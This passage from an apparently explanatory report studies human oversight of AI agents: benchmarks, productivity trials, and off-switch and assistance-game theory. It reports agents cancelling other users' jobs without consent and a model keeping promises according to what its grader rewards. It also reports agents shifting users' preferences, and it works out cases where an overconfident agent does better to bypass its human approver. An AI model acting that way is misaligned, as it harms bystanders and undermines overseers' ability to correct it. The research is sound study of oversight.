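- *Better alignment will make oversight unnecessary.* They reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that different people want different things from the same agent. Users who change their standards partway through a task would also still have to review the result, even with an agent that made no mistakes.

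But better agents can reduce the total harm even if people become worse at checking. Suppose an agent gets 20% of its answers wrong and its users miss half of the errors, so 10% of all answers contain an undetected error. If a later agent gets 2% wrong and its users miss 90% of the errors, the figure falls to 1.8%. The irony of automation then matters most for errors that are rare but very harmful.

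### How many agents can one person supervise?

Supervision gets harder when a person runs several agents at once. Robotics researchers estimate the maximum number with a quantity called fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{unattended time}}{\text{attention time}} + 1.$$

Unattended time is how long an agent can work usefully without help, and attention time is how long a person must then spend on it before it can continue. If an agent runs for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, fan-out is $12/3 + 1 = 5$. While the first agent works, the person can attend to four others for 3 minutes each and return to the first just as it stops.

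This is an upper limit because it assumes that the person has no spare time, that the agents never need help at the same moment, and that the person needs no time to remember what each agent was doing. If remembering takes 2 minutes, attention time rises to 5 minutes and fan-out falls to 3.4, so the person can keep only three agents fully busy.

The formula also doesn't measure how carefully a person checks, so someone can raise their fan-out by checking less. An agent that works alone for longer usually produces more to review, so longer unattended time may not allow the person to supervise more agents.

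In 2026 Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, though one also described sending small, separate problems to 20 cloud sessions. The developers often failed to notice that an agent had hit an error or was waiting for an answer, and one couldn't remember what they had told an agent to do.

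The researchers then built a tool that plans the work, keeps records and shows which agents need attention. In a trial with 16 developers, it raised the average peak number of agents from 2.3 to 3.3, and the average number of tasks completed from 4.2 to 5.7 out of six. Developers found it much easier to notice when an agent had finished or needed them, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The trial didn't require them to review the code, which is a major part of the work of supervision. If they had to check each result well enough to find silent defects, they could probably run fewer agents.

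### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to intervene, and to override, reverse or disregard those outputs.

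These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponed them for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

Some of the requirements are easy to build into a product, such as a stop button and a way to reverse a decision. Alertness to automation bias is harder to ensure because it also depends on the overseer's workload, knowledge and recent experience. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such rules for listing what overseers must be able to do without addressing whether they realistically can. A provider could test this by planting errors and counting how many typical overseers catch, but Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate.

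## When does human participation improve results, and when does it make them worse?

A person who works with an agent can rescue a task that the agent would have failed, but can also spoil one that it would have completed. Suppose an agent working alone fails a share $e$ of its tasks. If a person's participation rescues a share $c$ of those failures and spoils a share $s$ of the successes, the success rate changes by

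$$ec - (1-e)s.$$

Participation therefore helps only when $c/s$ is greater than $(1-e)/e$. This means $c$ must be greater than $s$ if the agent fails half its tasks, and more than 19 times $s$ if it fails 5% of them.

### The same tasks with and without a person

HAS-Bench, the source of the airline example at the start, runs the same tasks at different levels of human involvement. Wu and colleagues adapted its 397 tasks from two older benchmarks: 115 in coding, 100 in telecom support, 94 in retail, 31 in airline bookings, 30 in planning research and 27 in bargaining. At level A1 the agent has nobody to contact, while at A3 it can ask for clarification, feedback or approval from a person simulated by GPT-4.1.

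Across five models, the success rate was on average 8.4 percentage points higher at A3 than at A1 with domains weighted equally, and 8.6 points higher with tasks weighted equally. Wu and colleagues also publish the share of failures rescued in each domain, so we can calculate how many tasks the simulated person rescued and how many they spoiled.

| Model | Solved alone | Solved with a simulated person | Rescued | Spoiled |
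|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 141 | 73 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56 | 110 | 80 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 119 | 69 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73 | 90 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

For GPT-4.1, $c$ and $s$ were both about 24%, so participation helped only because the agent alone failed many more tasks than it completed. Some tasks would have switched between failure and success even without a person, since an agent can fail a task once and complete it the next time. Each model attempted each task only once per setting, so the counts include this random variation. Running A1 twice would show how large it is.

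An agent benefits from help only if it is capable enough to use it. Llama, the weakest model, gained nothing from working with a simulated person. The simulated person took 41% of the steps on coding tasks, but Llama produced gradable output in only 36% of those tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4 failed all of the research tasks, although it delivered a proposal in 87% of them. The person took only 11% of the steps, the lowest share for any model in any domain, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the agent settled on its own answer too early. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 13% of the same tasks alone and 67% with the person, who took 20% of the steps. Gains weren't generally larger when the person took more of the steps.

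### What the safety figure measures

Thirty-five of the tasks involve a protected action, such as changing a booking, that needs a person's permission. Wu and colleagues count a run as safe if the agent never takes such an action without permission. Safety averaged 26.9 points higher at A3 than at A1 and rose for all five models, including Llama.

The gain is real, but it only reflects whether the agent asks, which is close to the share $g$ of harmful actions that reach a person at all. It doesn't cover $d$, the share of those actions that the person refuses, so the safety score would still be 100% if the simulated person approved everything.

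### When the person takes the initiative

At A3 the simulated person mostly waits for the agent to ask, while at A4 they also volunteer information. Wu and colleagues compared the levels using GPT-4.1 on coding and research tasks, where the agent has the full specification from the start and can make a reasonable attempt alone.

| Domain | A1 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39% | 52% | 63% |
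| Research | 13% | 67% | 70% |

Moving from A3 to A4 turned 27 failed tasks into successes and 13 successes into failures. The change clearly helped in coding, where 19 tasks improved and 6 got worse. In research, 8 improved and 7 got worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A language model then attributed seven of the 13 new failures to premature intervention (six of them in research) and six to redundant or distracting input (five of them in coding). It attributed none to misleading input. Evidently, a correct message can do harm if it arrives while the agent is still exploring or repeats something the agent already has. But the model also attributed none of the failures to unrelated mistakes by the agent, which probably caused at least a few of them, given that the results come from single runs. Searching for an intervention to blame may have biased the model's attributions.

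The experiment is also a limited version of A4. The person provides one prepared piece of relevant information at a fixed turn, whatever the agent is doing. Someone who watched the work and chose when to step in might spoil fewer tasks. Much of the gain may also come from the information itself, in which case the person's initiative would matter mainly as a way of delivering it.

### Which kind of help suits which problem

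Wu and colleagues sorted the tasks by the reason a person is needed, then gave GPT-4.1 access to just one of clarification, feedback or control, or to all three. The first five rows of the table show the share of tasks failed at A1 that the agent solved with this help. The last row shows the share of tasks in which the agent took no protected action without approval.

| Reason for involving a person | Clarification | Feedback | Control | All three |
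|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks a fact | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| The request omits a constraint | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people have a say | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| The work needs repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changes | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| An action needs permission | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

Clarification did best when the agent needed something before it could start. Feedback was nearly as good for missing facts, probably because a wrong first attempt shows the person which facts the agent lacks. Feedback did much worse for omitted constraints, which Wu and colleagues suggest are more useful before the agent commits to a solution. It did better when people could judge a draft more easily than specify the result in advance, as when several people have to agree on it.

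In five of the six rows, one kind of help beat all three combined. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra kinds of help lead to redundant or badly timed exchanges and require more coordination. Each run also limits the number of exchanges, so an unnecessary question may use up a turn the agent needed for the work.

But five out of six is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares the best of three settings with a fourth. If all four were equally good and differed only by luck, the best of the three would win each row three times in four, and would win at least five of the six rows about 53% of the time. The differences are also small. The goal changes in only 18 tasks, so the 11-point lead for all three kinds of help there is at most two tasks.

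The result also depends on the measure. When Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for incomplete work, all three kinds of help together beat each kind alone in four of the six rows. Feedback alone kept its lead on both measures when several people had a say and when the work needed repeated checking. The evidence for leaving out the other kinds of help is strongest in those two cases.

Partial-credit scores also show a drawback of relying on approval. With control alone, the agent took no protected action without permission, but it scored 38.6% on those tasks, the lowest of the seven combinations tested. With all three kinds of help, it scored 47.4% and its safety rate was 97%, about one task short of 100%. An agent that never attempts the protected action counts as perfectly safe, so safety rates should be reported with a measure of completed work.

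### How much the person's style matters

Wu and colleagues also varied the simulated person's manner while keeping that person's goal, private information and permissions the same. Each domain had three styles. In coding, these were a novice who says little, a senior reviewer who gives detailed comments, and an impatient programmer who wants speed.

| Domain | Gap in success between best and worst style |
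|---|---|
| Bargaining | 63.0 points |
| Research | 33.4 points |
| Coding | 21.8 points |
| Airline | 6.5 points |
| Retail | 3.7 points |
| Telecom | 2.6 points |

In coding, the gap between the best and worst of the three styles is larger than the 13 points that GPT-4.1 gained from having a person at all. The very large gap in bargaining is less surprising, because one style is a hard bargainer who can hold out against a deal and another gives way easily, so the task is partly harder with one than with the other. Luck also widens the gap in bargaining and research, which have only about 30 tasks each.

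The share of steps taken by the person varied by at most four percentage points across styles. In telecom, style changed the number of questions the agent asked by about two per task but had little effect on success. Some customers therefore had to do more work to get the same result, which a success rate alone would not show.

### Would real people help as much?

GPT-4.1 was the agent in the most detailed tests, the default simulated person and the judge. In the research domain, where GPT-4.1 gained most, it therefore graded a proposal it had written with help from a simulated person that was also GPT-4.1. The service domains depend less on this judge, because software can check the final state of a database, and no language model decides whether a protected action had approval.

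Wu and colleagues tried other models as the simulated person on a sample of 60 tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 15% of them alone, 27% with another copy of itself as the person, 30% with Claude Sonnet 4, 33% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40% with DeepSeek-V3. Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent solved 8% alone, 12% with its own copy and 22% with GPT-4.1. So the gain doesn't depend on one choice of simulated person, and the default choice seems to have understated it. Both agents improved least when paired with themselves, perhaps because two copies of a model overlook the same things, but 60 tasks are too few to be sure.

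None of this shows that a language model behaves like a person. Four human reviewers examined 79 of the scenarios and passed 91% of them, which suggests that the tasks are realistic but not that the simulated people are. In Ask2Decide, real people were far more likely than the simulated user to leave out the fact that would have corrected a wrong plan. People like that would rescue fewer tasks in HAS-Bench. But simulated users don't always make the results look better. In Collaborative Gym, they helped less than real users did.

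### When the pair does worse than its better half

HAS-Bench compares the pair with the agent alone. A stricter test compares it with whichever of the two does better alone, and pairs have often failed that test in experiments with real people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (Hedges' $g$ = −0.23, a small effect). A company can therefore improve its employees' results by adding AI and still get worse results than the AI would produce alone.

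Combinations of people and AI tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's help 69%. To improve on an AI that is right 73% of the time, people have to correct a share of its errors more than 2.7 times as large as the share of its right answers they overrule. People who get barely half the reviews right by themselves will struggle to do that.

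Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results varied by task, with losses in making decisions and larger gains in creating content. A plausible reason is that a decision forces a person to accept or reject the AI's answer, often without knowing whether it is right, while someone writing a report can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the others. MIT Sloan's account of the study also lists creation with generative AI among the most promising uses.

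Most of these experiments predate LLM agents, and many involved an AI that gave a single recommendation. An agent that can ask questions and revise its work gives people more ways to contribute. The finding applies most directly to approval, where a person with less information than the agent makes the final decision about one action.

### Experiments with people at work

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), more than 2,000 people made advertisements for a think tank, each randomly paired with another person or an AI agent. People with an agent produced at least 50% more advertisements each. They wrote better text, but pairs of people produced better images. When the advertisements ran online, the two groups' work performed about equally well overall, so an agent was a good substitute for a human partner in this task. The experiment didn't include agents working alone, so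 it doesn't show how much the person paired with an agent contributed.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, studied experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that with AI the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

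These estimates probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI were left out. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and a pay cut from \$150 to \$50 an hour made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others started unrelated work while an agent was running, so it was unclear how many hours to count. METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

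In METR's later study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task and access to AI removed two of the earlier trial's worst problems.

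The developer trials measure what AI adds to a person, and the fixed-task trial measures what a better model adds. Neither isolates what the person adds to the agent. A developer could become twice as fast because the agent does nearly everything, while their own participation might add very little. Measuring the person's contribution requires a third group, in which the agent works on the same task alone.

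### Does help matter less as agents improve?

Agents increasingly finish work without human help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers delegate to coding agents. The table shows OpenAI's estimates of the share of these tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

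| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that better models might not account for the whole rise, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures also vary greatly by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

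Such progress could make participation less valuable, according to the formula at the start of this section. GPT-4.1 solved 23% of HAS-Bench's tasks alone, and participation added about 13 points. If an agent solved 46% alone and $c$ and $s$ both stayed at 24%, participation would add only about 2 points. If the agent solved more than roughly 50% alone, participation would make results worse.

In practice $c$ and $s$ would change. A better agent might ignore a distracting message that would have derailed GPT-4.1, which would lower $s$. The remaining failures would be harder, which might lower $c$. People can also lower $s$ by leaving the agent alone until there is evidence of a problem, such as a failed test, and this restraint matters more as agents improve.

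People still contribute judgement that agents lack. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that researchers in OpenAI's interviews criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

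Help that provides information doesn't lose its value in the same way. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna, a far stronger model than any in HAS-Bench, still failed nearly every software job unless it could question the client. Its extra capability let it build what the client described, which Llama could not have done, but didn't let it guess what the client wanted.

The same holds when a person has to carry out a step. In HAS-Bench's telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 2% alone and 9% with a simulated customer who could operate the phone. Wu and colleagues adapted these tasks from τ²-Bench, where current models solve nearly all of the tasks. With the customer's help, a current model would presumably solve many more of the adapted tasks too, but it still couldn't operate the phone itself. In such tasks, the measured benefit of human participation would grow as agents improve.

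## Does human participation keep an agent aligned with what people want?

A more capable agent needs less help with the work, but it can still finish a task in a way its user would have rejected. The main theoretical case for keeping people involved is that if an agent aims to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, the person's decisions give it information it needs. Such an agent would ask questions, accept corrections and let the person switch it off, because all of these help it achieve that aim.

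### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a formal model, now usually called an assistance game. It has two players, a person and an agent. At each step both see the state $s$ of the world and choose actions $a^H$ and $a^R$, and both receive the same reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The person knows what they want, written $\theta$, but the agent starts with only a probability for each possible value of $\theta$. If an airline passenger wants economy class and the agent books business, the agent loses as much as the passenger does.

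The person and the agent share a reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the agent has a reason to learn. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the agent then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and each staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta = 0.52$, a person who ignored the agent would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The agent would conclude that they prefer paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the agent can infer that they value both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.04 at first and gains 3.2 later. This works only if the agent interprets the person's action as a lesson, and such an agent may misread people who aren't trying to teach it.

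### Why an uncertain agent would keep its off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the model to a single decision. The agent can take an action worth $U$ to the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action with probability $\pi(U)$. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

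$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}.$$

A person who always judges correctly allows the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting then removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so $\Delta$ can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either way. Even a fairly confident agent has no reason to disable its off switch, because this person would use it only to prevent a bad outcome.

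Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | −1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 9 |
| Defers to a person who allows every good action and stops 13.6% of harmful ones | 0.36 |
| Defers to a person who allows 97% of actions regardless of their value | −0.97 |

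The 13.6% is the share of dangerous commands that testers refused in Anthropic's approval study. The payoffs are invented, and they matter a great deal. If the person stops a share $d$ of harmful actions and also refuses a share $f$ of good ones, deferring is worth

$$V = 9(1-f) - 10(1-d).$$

With $d = 0.136$, the agent should switch itself off if the person refuses more than 4% of good actions, if each request takes more than 0.36 of the person's time, or if the harm is 105 instead of 100. Deferring is still better than acting without asking unless the person refuses more than 15% of good actions, so a weak reviewer can be better than none even when the action isn't worth proposing.

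The last row of the table shows why the person's decision must depend on the action's value. Someone who approves nearly everything gives the agent almost no information, and the agent would do better to switch itself off.

The result also depends on how uncertain the agent is. If it puts the chance of harm at 1%, acting alone is worth 8.9 by its own estimate. Deferring to someone who stops 13.6% of harmful actions and refuses 5% of good ones is worth 8.54, so the agent does better to bypass them. But if the true chance of harm is 10%, acting alone is worth −1 and deferring is worth −0.09. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

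Sometimes the agent is right to bypass the person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty isn't enough by itself, since the agent in the 1% example is uncertain and still bypasses the person.

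Finally, the agent's goals have to match the person's. Training doesn't guarantee this. Whether a late version of OpenAI's o3 kept a promise depended largely on what it predicted its grader would reward. An agent like that has no reason to accept a person's veto unless the grader rewards it for doing so.

### People who misjudge, and people who lack the facts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do allow for human error. They use a formula in which people mostly slip when little is at stake:

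$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. At $\beta = 10$, the person blocks almost all actions worth −100 but is overcautious about those worth +10, allowing only 73% of them. Deferring is then worth about 6.6.

Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. No value of $\beta$ can reproduce this, because the formula never gives a harmful action more than a 50% chance of approval. It describes someone who weighs up each action imperfectly, not someone who clicks "approve" without reading. A designer who relied on the formula would overestimate how much protection routine approval provides.

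Even a careful person can make the wrong decision if they lack facts that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent has code to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the agent knows which system the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

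| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks before running code, a person on the old system should refuse, because running it is worth −1 on average, and a person on the new system should agree, because running it is worth +2 on average. This gives an expected value of 1. The agent can raise that to 1.75 by running code for the old system without asking and requesting permission only when the code is for the new system. So an agent may have good reason not to ask even when it shares the person's aims and the person is perfectly rational.

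In this case, if the request also identifies the system the code is for, the person can decide correctly every time, and the expected value rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone. Partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, are less reliable and sometimes make it optimal for the agent to defer less often.

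### A test in a working system

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in the game Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The person and the assistant each gain a point for every correct block and lose a point for every wrong one.

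A standard reinforcement learning method learned to avoid acting because most of its guesses early in training were wrong, so it built almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. To predict the goal, a neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at every position in the grid. The network also predicts what the person will do next. The assistant then simulates possible sequences of moves and uses these predictions to estimate how many points each sequence would earn.

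With a simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3% and saved the person only about four actions. Sixteen real people then built houses with each assistant and with a human expert. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. When AssistanceZero built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it often removed the rest.

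These results depended on how the researchers modelled people during training. Models that assumed people make almost no mistakes in pursuing their goals were bad at predicting real players and produced the least helpful assistants. The best model combined planning with imitation of recorded play, although the recordings came from only five people.

The experiment shows that an agent can act usefully while unsure of the goal, and learn the goal from a real person's behaviour. It doesn't test whether the agent would accept being switched off when it disagrees. It also doesn't test goals that are hard to write down, because the trainers had the exact blueprint and could score every block.

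Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how AssistanceZero, which isn't a language model, might be adapted to train one. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge the finished work against the task description. An assistant that only convinced the user that it had succeeded would get no reward. This removes one of the incentives that training on approval creates for flattery and false reports. However, the assistant would then depend on how well the written descriptions capture what people want and how closely the simulated user resembles real ones.

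### Do language models keep track of what they don't know?

An LLM agent can sound unsure without having anything like a probability estimate for each thing its user might want. Training on human approval does little to encourage such estimates, because raters often prefer a confident answer to a clarifying question.

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether models ask for clarification when they are uncertain, using a simple game where a model has to work out which object a description refers to. GPT-5-mini asked more often when it was uncertain, but the Qwen2.5-VL models' requests were only weakly related to their uncertainty. When people answered the models' questions, performance rarely improved, because many of the questions were uninformative. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), three models asked more questions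 when their stated beliefs were more spread out, but those beliefs did not reliably predict when a model was about to place the wrong piece. Many of these models are now old, but both results suggest that a model can have some information about its own uncertainty and use it poorly.

Developers can also build the uncertainty into the software around the model. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, do this with a method called REVOIR, which treats each conversation as an assistance game:

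1. A language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and rates how well each fits the conversation.
2. It proposes questions and simulates the answer a user would give under each hypothesis.
3. It estimates how much better its next action would be after each answer.
4. The agent asks the best question if the expected improvement exceeds the cost to the user. Otherwise it acts.

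In simulated cooking tasks, users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When the prompt included examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less when users could easily correct an answer afterwards, as the theory recommends. Ordinary reasoning agents generally asked fewer questions when they had more time to reason. They seemed to spend the time improving their answer to one interpretation of the request.

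REVOIR makes the agent's uncertainty explicit, but the same language model supplies the hypotheses about the user's preferences. If the user's real preference is not among them, REVOIR will compare the wrong possibilities, even if it calculates carefully. The method also considers only one question at a time, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users.

### When preferences change, or the agent changes them

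The original assistance game treats $\theta$ as fixed, but users change their minds. Some of these changes fit the model if we assume that the user, like the agent, starts out partly ignorant of $\theta$. A traveller who rejects a six-hour layover after seeing one may have disliked long layovers all along without thinking about them. Showing the traveller a draft then helps both sides learn $\theta$.

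Deciding what an agent should do is harder when the preference itself changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both preferences are real and the assistant can't satisfy both, so learning more about Alice won't settle which one it should follow.

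The problem gets worse if the agent can influence the change. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he values the first one a system shows him at −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, so he values each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total value, using Bob's preferences at each moment, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Using his initial preferences throughout avoids this, but if Bob already believes the theories when he starts using the system, it will keep showing them to him even if he would otherwise have lost interest.

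Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to define success for an agent when people's preferences change. Each definition either leaves the agent some incentive to influence people in unwanted ways or is so cautious that the agent should do nothing in many situations. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change without a complete theory of how. But unlike many AI agents, a friend usually influences only a few people and isn't trained on millions of ratings.

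Influence can also be subtler than this. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that clarifying questions can make users feel better understood and more willing to accept an answer, even when it still contains problems. A question can therefore give the agent better information while weakening the user's later check of its work. This matters for the off-switch argument because an agent that affects how people judge its work is no longer learning from an independent source. It would help if someone who took no part in the conversation did the final check.

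### Whose preferences?

The assistance game includes only one person, but an agent's work often affects several. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing aims only as a possible extension.

Some tasks involve many people but only one goal. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) introduces PeopleJoin, a benchmark set in simulated organisations of 2 to 20 people. The agent receives a request from one person, works out which colleagues might have the information, questions them and compiles an answer. The difficulty is finding the information, since the colleagues aren't competing for anything.

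*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies cases where users do compete, such as researchers sharing a computing budget or patients who need appointments at a full clinic. It compares one agent that serves all users with a team of agents, one per user, that can exchange messages. The table shows results for two models in three of the four settings.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: one agent for all / one each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all / one each |
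|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Software release: share of the best possible value | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. In the teams, the user's agent nearly always passed the request on, but the agent that placed the order often hadn't read it yet.

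Selfishness was only part of the problem. When agents shared a computing budget, many in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Better procedures also closed much of the gap. When software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages, the agent honoured the request in 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score to 95%, above the single agent's 84%.

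A single agent that serves everyone still needs a way to weigh one person's request against another's. In these experiments, the researchers assigned each job a value and used those values to score the results. A real laboratory rarely has a list of such values, and its members might disagree about what should be on it.

Some agents also harmed other users directly. In the computing task, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other researchers' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 judged whether there was consent in every run, including its own, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't check its judgements against people's. Runs with this interference usually had better overall scores than other runs of the same scenario, so scoring agents by total output would reward the interference.

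Asking the user for approval may not prevent this kind of harm. Suppose cancelling a colleague's job is worth +10 to the user and −30 to the colleague. A user who considers only their own interests, and judges them perfectly, will approve every time and have no reason to report a problem afterwards. Many users do care about their colleagues, but they may not know whose job the agent is about to cancel. More reliable protection would come from the people affected or someone who represents them. For example, the computing system could require the owner's permission to cancel a job. The reviewer who rejected an agent's unauthorised change to public software had a similar role.

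### Should human-agent systems come before autonomy?

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that developers should concentrate on systems in which people and agents work together before pursuing full autonomy, mainly because agents still make things up, they misread ambiguous goals, and it is legally unclear who is responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm. A person working with the agent can correct it, explain the goal and answer for the result. They would measure progress by how well agents work with people rather than by how independently they operate.

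They also acknowledge problems with their proposal. Evaluations often ignore the time and effort people contribute, and simulated users don't vary as much as real ones.

Making users responsible for an agent's actions clarifies whom to blame, but it doesn't help them catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues observe that the burden of oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, who have to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent with few tools. They still want human oversight, because they argue that testing before release can't anticipate everything a flexible agent might do. In their view, somebody has to assess the agent's actions as it runs, and developers should design for that person's needs.

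The alternative is to leave routine decisions to automated checks and have people set goals and make high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's auto mode comes close to this. Zou and colleagues also want people to take control in high-stakes situations, so the two positions differ mainly on the many ordinary steps in between.

The off-switch calculation doesn't automatically favour a person for those steps. It favours whichever judge can best tell good actions from bad ones. Using the same invented payoffs, and the error rates of the automatic checkers in Claude Code from earlier tests, a check is worth:

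| What the checker has to judge | Harmful actions allowed | Good actions blocked | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 0.4% | 7.9 |
| Ambiguous requests, limits unstated | 67% | 42% | −1.5 |
| The same requests, limits stated | 8% | 2% | 8.0 |

For clearly dangerous commands, the check is far better than the inattentive reviewer, whose value is 0.36. When nobody has stated the limits, the check is worse than none, but adding one sentence about what the user permits makes it valuable again. These rates come from small or separate tests, so the exact values mean little. But the pattern suggests people may contribute more by explaining what they want than by approving each step.

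Supporters of human-agent systems would need to show that real users, doing their ordinary work, catch harmful actions that automated checks miss, and still catch them after months of routine approvals. They would also need to show that the benefit is worth the users' time. Evidence that a person and an agent together outperform the agent alone isn't enough, because an agent with an automated check might do as well.

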